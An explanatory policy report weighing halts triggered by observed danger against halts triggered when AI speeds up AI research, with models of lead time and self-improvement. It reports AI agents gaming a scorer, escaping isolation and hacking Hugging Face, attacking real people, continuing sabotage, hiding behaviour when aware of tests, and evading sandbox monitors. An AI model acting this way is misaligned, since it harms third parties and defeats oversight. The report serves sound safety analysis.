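# Halting AI Development at Research-Automation Milestones Before Harm Appears

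## How AI speeds up AI research

A halt at a research-automation milestone is a proposed stop to developing the most capable ("frontier") AI systems once AI substantially speeds up AI research. Its proponents would not wait for an accident, an attack or proof that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They focus on research speed because AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones, so one gain in capability can bring the next forward. Handing over some or all of this work to AI is called AI research automation. The proposal and the objections to it both depend on how companies build frontier systems, how much of that work AI has taken over, and how much of the resulting progress outsiders can see.

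### Building a frontier model

Frontier models are large neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. During training, a computer adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an immense collection of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during post-training.

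Most of the research happens around these large runs. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the way the network updates its connections. Someone writes the code and tries the idea on a small model, because a full-size run is too expensive for an untested idea. Depending on the results, the team drops the idea or tests it at a larger scale, and the ideas that still work go into the next large run. The team then tests what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely, and the findings suggest what to try next. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental work of this sort, with ideas that change the whole field arriving years apart.

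AI has automated some parts of AI research further than others, and coding the furthest. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, although that share is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Claude also matches or outperforms skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified well. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents (copies of the model that plan and act with little supervision) worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for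 about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

AI is also taking over evaluation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents generate the data and environments for testing new models, then filter and summarise the findings. People review only a small part of what the agents do.

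The main research task still left to people is choosing what to try. Anthropic tested how well models do this by asking them for the next step at 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before the human researcher took a detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This sample favors the models because it includes only moments when the human had room to improve. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that models are getting better at choosing next steps, but they don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's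 staff.

Smaller developers report a similar boundary. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. They put running experiments and deploying the model at level four, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set. They put designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level two, where people still specify the procedure. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes delegating more to AI. People wrote down their know-how once, as short procedures with reusable code, and an OpenAI coding agent then made the concrete decisions in developing a 27-billion-parameter model for industrial coding. The resulting model competes with much larger systems at industrial coding, though it is compact and the initial expertise came from people.

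Open-ended research remains harder for AI agents. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a study in which agents received the research questions of papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

### Effective compute and software progress

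"Compute" means computing power, and also the number of calculations a training run uses. A company can improve its models by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. Software progress is the improvement that comes from these better methods when computing power is held fixed. Researchers combine both sources of improvement in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress.

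Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with a third of the compute. If the company trains a new model on 100 units, it has 300 units of effective compute without buying more chips. If it had also doubled its chips, it would have 600.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives rough industry-wide rates of yearly growth. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. At these rates, if a company froze its stock of chips, better algorithms would still triple its effective compute in one year and raise it ninefold in two. All the rates are uncertain, and one estimate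 cited in the report puts the algorithmic gain at about sixfold a year.

Estimates of this kind rely on past data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, identifies later models that match the capabilities of earlier ones and compares the compute that each needed. Companies were also buying more chips every year during that period, so the ninefold figure is an unreliable guide to what would happen if they stopped. Some innovations help mainly in large training runs, so their measured benefit rises as budgets rise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from its experiments that two such innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data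 it trains on. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up. The disagreement matters for automation because AI agents already do that kind of small-scale work well. It also means that, although any single software improvement needs no new chips, the long-run rate of progress may depend on them.

Software progress is much harder to monitor than growth in a company's stock of chips, which requires purchases, buildings and power supplies. A better training method is a change in code or data that a company can apply on machines it already owns. Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep such methods secret. METR, an outside research organisation, saw Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative,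 saying it could help other developers move faster.

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from software or what the company is using internally. Most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* in 2025 believed that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because companies that delay releases lose ground to competitors. One of them, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, expected this to change if internal systems came to drive most research, because a company would then gain more by keeping its best model to itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does give figures for the share of research that AI leads, the oversight of agents and the use of compute. But such reporting is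 voluntary and sporadic, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that each company chooses its own metrics.

### Recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio). Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, *What "RSI" means*, 2026).

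"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one may find each improvement harder than the last, in which case progress would continue without exploding. The argument also gives no timescale, and it starts from a machine that is better than every human at everything. Current discussions start much earlier, with systems that do part of AI research.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the term only for a loop that needs no human intervention, but Genewein and colleagues also include weak forms in which people take part, and think these are already happening. AI helps write research code, analyse experiments and design chips. Models can also produce training data for their successors. A model that spends a long time on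 a hard problem may reach a better answer than it would give at once, and the next model can learn directly from that answer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two ways that AI progress speeds up AI research. More capable AI can perform a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI can use the same chips to complete more of the tasks it can already perform. A company may therefore gain research labour by making its model cheaper to run, even if the model becomes no more capable.

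As long as people direct the work, though, they also limit its pace. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. A project might need eight weeks of coding and experiments and two weeks of human decisions. If AI does the coding and experiments eight times faster, the project takes three weeks instead of ten. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take two weeks. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude was writing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

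With full automation, human labour would no longer limit the pace of research. The research workforce would also grow, because a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel. Thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The copies would still need chips, and their experiments would still take time, so compute would become the main constraint. Under the definition Pistillo and colleagues use, full automation means that agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. A flawed system could then pass its flaws to the next generation without anyone in a position to notice.

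### Fast takeoff

A fast takeoff, which some writers call "FOOM", is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability within months or less. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee it. If AI doubled the pace of progress and the pace then held steady, a company would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, which would not be a fast takeoff. For a fast takeoff, each gain must speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research and the shortage of compute. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

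The term refers to what AI can do, and the rest of the world may change more slowly. Anthropic notes that even if AI built its own successors, greater intelligence could not reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use, or move up an election date set by a constitution.

In June 2026 Anthropic thought AI development would probably become substantially automated, with people still setting directions and judging results. It considered a stall unlikely and full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. At the end of November AISI said people still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

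## Halts triggered by observed danger and halts triggered by a research milestone

AI is taking over research gradually, so anyone who proposes a halt has to specify what would start it. A reactive trigger starts a halt when someone observes harm, dangerous behaviour or a directly dangerous capability. A capability is directly dangerous if someone could use the model as it stands to do serious damage, for example by following its instructions for making a biological weapon. A milestone trigger starts a halt when AI research automation or research speedup reaches a set level, whether or not anyone has observed danger. Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress, so a speedup of two means that AI doubles the pace.

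A reactive trigger halts development only after someone finds something dangerous in what a model does or can do. The halt can still come before any harm, for example if a test shows that a model can guide an amateur through making a weapon. Under a milestone trigger, it is enough to find that AI is doing a certain share of the research or speeding it up by a certain factor.

Both kinds of halt differ from a fixed compute cap, which limits the size of a training run regardless of what the resulting model can do. Models could keep improving under a cap because it doesn't limit software progress. Both also differ from an unconditional ban, which starts on a given date and requires no observation. Some proposals combine a ban with a cap, such as a ban on training any system more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) that uses a compute limit to define "more powerful".

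| Rule | What someone must observe | When the halt starts | What evidence the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive trigger | Harm, dangerous behaviour or a directly dangerous capability | After an incident or a worrying test result | An incident, perhaps with a victim, or a test result |
| Milestone trigger | AI research automation or research speedup at a set level | At that level, even if nothing has gone wrong | Figures on research, mostly from the companies themselves |
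| Fixed compute cap | The size of a training run | When a run would exceed the cap | Chip purchases, data centres and power use |
| Unconditional ban | Nothing | On the date the ban takes effect | Only the general case for a ban |

### The if-then tradition

Both kinds of trigger come from "if-then commitments". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives their general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type.

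Karnofsky argues that a good tripwire capability must have a plausible route to harm and require protections difficult enough to need preparation. It must also carry either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. His provisional list has six capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns large-scale persuasion. The sixth is a research milestone, the ability to automate AI research and development or dramatically accelerate it.

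Karnofsky makes tripwires testable by pairing them with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could practically run. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passes might still be unable to cause a real disaster, but no practical test could then show whether it can. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

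The same reasoning applies to the commitments themselves. Companies do not wait for a full cost-benefit analysis or a consensus before building larger systems, so Karnofsky thinks they should not wait for either before committing to protections. Researching every detail thoroughly could take years, and by then prevention might be much harder or impossible.

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, supporters of a "conditional pause" proposed a stricter version. Regulators would require developers to stop improving a system's capabilities once it reached a risk threshold on fairly standardised tests, with some margin for error. Work could resume only when the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. For example, a developer would stop when its model could perform, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

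Supporters preferred a conditional pause to an immediate ban because a later halt would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, which might make a longer halt politically possible. They also expected more people to accept a rule against building very dangerous systems than a rule against all systems beyond a certain size. Supporters conceded that an immediate ban would be simpler and harder to game, and that a conditional pause might come too late. To reduce that risk, they proposed setting the threshold low.

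A conditional pause takes effect before harm occurs, but it depends on tests that reveal how risky a model is. A milestone trigger is also an if-then rule, but it doesn't require such tests.

### Four test cases

Suppose a new model doubles the pace of progress and passes every safety test. A milestone trigger set at a twofold speedup starts a halt, but a reactive trigger does not, because nobody has observed anything dangerous.

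Whether the milestone halt is an overreaction depends partly on how much reassurance a clean test result provides. AISI tested whether several Claude models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution because models increasingly recognise tests and these tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Even a perfect test would apply only to the model tested, and supporters of a milestone halt are mainly worried about the next models, which would now arrive in half the time. The company could test each of those as well and stop at the first failure, which is a reasonable plan if the tests still work on more capable models and the testers can keep up.

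The reverse situation is a serious, unplanned attack by AI agents while progress is slow. Such an attack took place in July 2026, and although progress was not slow then, the example works equally well if one imagines that it was. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, without human direction, agents that should have worked in isolation found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

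METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The breach was serious, although Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) describes its immediate consequences as limited.

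This incident would set off a reactive trigger but not a milestone trigger. OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while smaller ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and links the measures to an upcoming model, Astra, which OpenAI had determined might have reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The company was therefore responding both to harm and to a directly dangerous capability.

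AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a smaller halt. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people outside their task. It then tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reconsidered the design of the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

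In these halts, investigators could trace what had gone wrong and use the repairs to judge when work might restart. A milestone halt lacks this practical advantage because a high research speedup does not point to any particular fault. The attack is also a good reason not to replace reactive triggers with milestone triggers, since a company with only a milestone rule would have had no instruction to stop. A halt policy can include both, with either one enough to start a halt.

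More chips can double the pace of progress too. Suppose an index of AI capability used to rise 10 points a year. After a company buys many more chips, it rises 20 points a year, but it would have risen 18 without AI's help in research. The research speedup is therefore only 20 divided by 18, or about 1.1, so a milestone trigger set at a twofold speedup would not start a halt.

The case for treating AI's contribution to rapid progress differently from that of chips is that AI's contribution can lead to recursive self-improvement. Chips do not have this effect on their own, and another doubling would require another round of purchases. However, a larger stock of chips can also run more AI researchers, so it is hard to measure how much each cause contributed. The distinction may also seem arbitrary, because people have equally little time to adapt whatever the cause. Those who object to rapid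 progress from any source would do better to write a rule about the pace itself, or to cap compute.

AI could also reach the milestone without anyone knowing. Suppose it doubles the pace of progress in January, but the company doesn't establish this until the following January. This delay between reaching a trigger level and knowing about it is called the detection lag. During that year, the company makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate, or more if the speedup keeps growing. If the rule covers any speedup at or above the set level, the halt is still due, but it starts a year late, with more capable systems already in use. If one of those systems had caused serious harm in the meantime, a reactive trigger would have halted development sooner.

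A year without disaster is only weak evidence that the milestone was harmless, because the concern was always about later systems, some of which are only now arriving. A better response to the lag is to borrow the presumption behind limit evals. The rule could treat AI as having reached a twofold speedup once the best available measurements can no longer rule it out. That would shorten the lag but cause more false alarms.

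### Is faster research a dangerous capability?

Karnofsky's list includes AI research alongside weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests an objection to the distinction between danger triggers and milestone triggers. If the ability to speed up AI research is itself a dangerous capability, a milestone trigger is a reactive trigger for one more danger.

Halts triggered by observed danger and halts triggered by a research milestone can both act on a capability before it has hurt anyone, and a company could test for weapons knowledge and research ability in the same round. If "dangerous capability" covers anything that could eventually lead to catastrophe, it includes the research milestone. But a model that gives good advice on biological weapons is dangerous as soon as a malicious person can use it, while one that writes training code and runs experiments may be harmless in itself, with the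 danger coming from the more capable systems it helps to build.

Under a milestone trigger, no one has to identify a victim, an attacker or an act of disobedience before a halt. The trigger would apply even if the model were honest, followed every instruction and were protected by excellent security.

Using a research milestone as the trigger also changes which protections are useful. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, and it can guard the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) against theft. Neither measure slows research inside the company, where staff want the model's help. Karnofsky's criteria consider what a model could do if it were widely deployed, but a research model can have its full effect even if the company never releases it. The remaining options are to slow the research or to check each new system before giving it more of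 the work.

A milestone trigger is weaker in one respect, because it depends on a forecast. A limit eval can give testers fairly direct evidence that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, but no test of today's model can show that its successors will be dangerous. Hiring skilled researchers and building data centres also lead to more capable AI, and few people would call for a halt over either. Supporters of a milestone trigger must therefore show that automated research is likely to speed up in a way that ordinary investment is not, and that people would have too little time to respond. Without that argument, a halt could stop a useful and well-behaved system because of a danger that never arrives.

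### How danger can go unnoticed

Waiting for harm to appear works well for some risks. In Karnofsky's example, if criminals began to use AI for fraud on a large scale, the early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, and losses could fall before the damage became too great. The early harm is visible and limited, and the victims have the motive and the means to respond. A reactive trigger is much less reliable when harm comes late, when people misread the first signs, or when a model behaves differently during tests.

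Recognising danger can take a long time even when agents leave plenty of evidence, as it did at OpenAI. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those observations were, and the company soon resumed its tests. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but the OpenAI security alert that led to the discovery came eight days later, on 19 July. The company at first saw the episode mainly as a security problem, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

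Better practice could have shortened the delay. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger is still reactive, but it no longer requires proof of danger.

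Faster alerts are less useful if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves well as a result. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently after release. A reactive trigger that relied on those tests would then fail to halt development when a halt was most needed.

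AI models already often recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trial in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its makers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

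Anthropic examined its models' internal activity to see whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for its earlier model Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figures are good reason to doubt a clean test result, but they don't show that the model was cheating or hiding anything.

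Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the AISI incident, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who dismisses bad behaviour because the model "knew" that nothing was real could therefore miss a genuine warning. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway, and a reactive trigger would need to do the same.

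Monitoring models during real work avoids some of the problems of staged tests, but it is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), describes an experiment in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes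 that required the most complex actions. Monitoring still works against many attempts, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

A model that recognises tests might also hide its skill at research. Hiding it would be harder in everyday work, where a company wants the help and can see whether projects finish sooner. A milestone trigger is more vulnerable to poor reporting, because the people best placed to notice a speedup are employees of the company that would have to stop.

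## The timing argument for halting early

Supporters of a milestone trigger mainly argue that once someone observes danger, too little time may remain to stop. Davidson, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of this argument in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He warned that AI might greatly speed up its own development just when extremely dangerous capabilities were emerging and existing alignment methods were starting to fail. He proposed that companies pause once AI had doubled the pace of software progress, unless they already had certain protections in place.

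### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When AI does enough of AI research, progress may feed on itself, with each advance bringing the next one sooner.
2. Decisive danger may appear only late in that process.
3. An effective halt takes time.
4. The milestone comes early enough to leave that time.
5. Therefore, only a milestone trigger leaves enough time for a halt.

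The argument assumes only that progress could feed itself and that danger could appear late, so supporters need to show that the combination is likely enough to prepare for, not that either is certain. The conclusion that only an early trigger leaves enough time is less cautious. It holds only if danger appears late, because a reactive trigger would also leave enough time if danger appeared early. The argument also leaves open whether the benefits of an early halt outweigh its drawbacks, including the loss of whatever people would have learned by waiting.

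Danger could become visible only late. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement could make each released model much more capable than the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. CSET's workshop report describes a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside AI companies, with few effects visible from outside until the resulting systems begin operating in the world. But warning signs may also appear early. GovAI's review of the evidence on intelligence explosions notes that AI could surpass people at hacking or mathematics long before it surpasses them at everything, and society would then have more time to respond.

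How long a halt takes depends on who has to stop. OpenAI could pause some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack, but no company can make its rivals do the same. Davidson expected coordination to be especially hard because companies cannot easily see one another's software progress. A cautious company might continue for fear that a less careful one was about to pull ahead. Governments usually need even longer. GovAI's review warns that some safeguards take years to establish and that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. It therefore recommends preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

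### Lead time

Whether a halt comes soon enough depends on three intervals. The lead time runs from the milestone to the point at which AI is too dangerous to stop. The detection lag comes first, and the reaction time then runs from the moment when people know about the milestone to an effective halt. The halt succeeds only if

detection lag + reaction time < lead time.

The same condition applies to a reactive trigger, except that its lead time starts when danger first becomes observable.

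A purely illustrative example shows how self-feeding progress shortens the lead time. A "year's worth" is the progress researchers made in one year before AI sped them up. At the milestone, the pace is two years' worth of progress per year. The pace then doubles with each further k years' worth of progress, and AI becomes too dangerous to stop when it is G years' worth beyond the milestone.

After x years' worth of progress, the pace is 2 × 2^(x/k). Each small step forward takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the pace. Adding up these times from x = 0 to x = G gives

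lead time = k/(2 ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−G/k)) years.

With k = 1 and G = 3, the lead time is about 7.6 months. The first year's worth of progress takes 4.3 months, the second takes 2.2 and the third takes 1.1. At a constant pace of 2, the same three years' worth would have taken 18 months.

Suppose the first clear warning of danger comes after 2.5 of the three years' worth of progress. The rest would take six months at the old pace, but AI is now advancing more than 11 times as fast, so a reactive trigger leaves only about two weeks. A milestone trigger leaves much more time if people notice the milestone at once. If they take six months, however, AI has already made 1.7 years' worth of progress, and about 1.6 months remain. A halt that takes three months to arrange would therefore succeed if people noticed the milestone after one month, but fail if they took six.

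The result depends heavily on how strongly progress feeds on itself. The table gives the lead time in months for different assumptions.

| How the pace changes after the milestone | Danger 1 year's worth away | Danger 3 years' worth away | Danger 6 years' worth away |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| It doubles every 3 years' worth | 5.4 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| It doubles every year's worth | 4.3 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

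If the pace of AI progress doubles with every year's worth of progress at the old pace, a danger six years' worth away arrives less than a month later than one three years' worth away, because the extra progress happens so quickly. An earlier milestone would help more. If the same feedback were already at work, a trigger at 1.5 times the old pace would come nearly three months before a trigger at twice the old pace.

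The example probably exaggerates the speed of the final stage. In the fastest case, the formula makes progress infinite after about 8.7 months. Ord shows that this requires the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. Someone still has to train a model or run an experiment before anyone can build on the result. With a minimum generation time, progress could still accelerate faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite by any fixed date. The last two weeks in the example might therefore stretch to months, which would help a single company more than it would help governments negotiating a joint halt.

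An early trigger leaves more time to halt, but speed still matters. In the example, cutting the detection lag from six months to one gains five months, more than lowering the trigger to 1.5 does. A company or government that relied on a milestone would therefore also need to measure quickly and prepare the halt in advance.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers would use up the easiest improvements.

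In their toy model, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though each improvement is harder to find. When every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the process earlier.

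Eth and Davidson express this balance as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Image recognition data suggest an r of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out some gains, such as improvements made after a model's initial training.

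Eth and Davidson then consider two bottlenecks. One is computing power for experiments. Researchers made past discoveries while the supply of chips was growing, so a fixed supply might lead to fewer. AI researchers could respond by designing better experiments or drawing conclusions from smaller ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Even so, they lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

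The other bottleneck is the time it takes to train each new system. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the last, the company could in principle finish any number of runs within eight months. This again assumes that runs can become arbitrarily short, which Ord doubts. Davidson's toy model suggests that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Allowing for both bottlenecks, Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

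More recent estimates cited in GovAI's review put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck arose, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. In the illustrative example, the pace would rise that quickly from its old level if k were about 1.2, so k = 1 is not an extreme choice. But these estimates apply after full automation. A twofold speedup could come well before then, while parts of the work are still slowed by people, and the feedback would be weaker, so the example may understate the time available at the milestone.

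Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does not require full automation. He models a company's people, AI systems and procedures together, and asks whether a small improvement leads to further improvements that are larger or smaller than itself. The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ.

Here *a* measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further research gets harder. The effects of improvements grow over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

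For instance, if a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the gain survives, R is 0.75. If the company streamlined its testing and review so that 80% survived, R would rise to 1.2, even if its AI got no better at research. Burtsev's model implies that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of capability. It also need not last, because R falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find. While it lasts, the length of the development cycle limits its speed, because an initial advantage can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research the company does.

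Burtsev runs the model with a six-month delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. With no feedback, AI takes 72 years to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman. Feedback too weak to push R above 1 still cuts this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tries cuts it to less than six months. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the results show how much the timing depends on them, but not which strength is realistic.

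In Burtsev's model, progress may look like ordinary acceleration when R first rises above 1, so self-amplification could be under way before the pace has doubled. The milestone would then come later than the timing argument assumes. Conversely, a company could double its pace while R was still below 1, and a halt would interrupt progress that was not feeding on itself. Burtsev also shows that companies learning from one another can jointly pass the threshold when none passes it alone, which measuring each company separately could miss.

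Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers, chips or other outside input. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale.

Their calculation follows a loop in which better algorithms produce better AI, which then speeds up research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so they assume that multiplying effort by some factor multiplies efficiency by the same factor. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by more than 2.7, so each point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

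The available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold increase in productivity. That is about 9% per point, whereas at 15% productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller than on engineers' own tasks. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing, so newer models may have added more per point.

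GovAI's review also concludes that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. The review cites Cunningham and colleagues for this point, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their estimate is rough, and they say they have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research. But the estimate shows that a twofold speedup differs from self-sustaining acceleration, because the speedup could hold steady.

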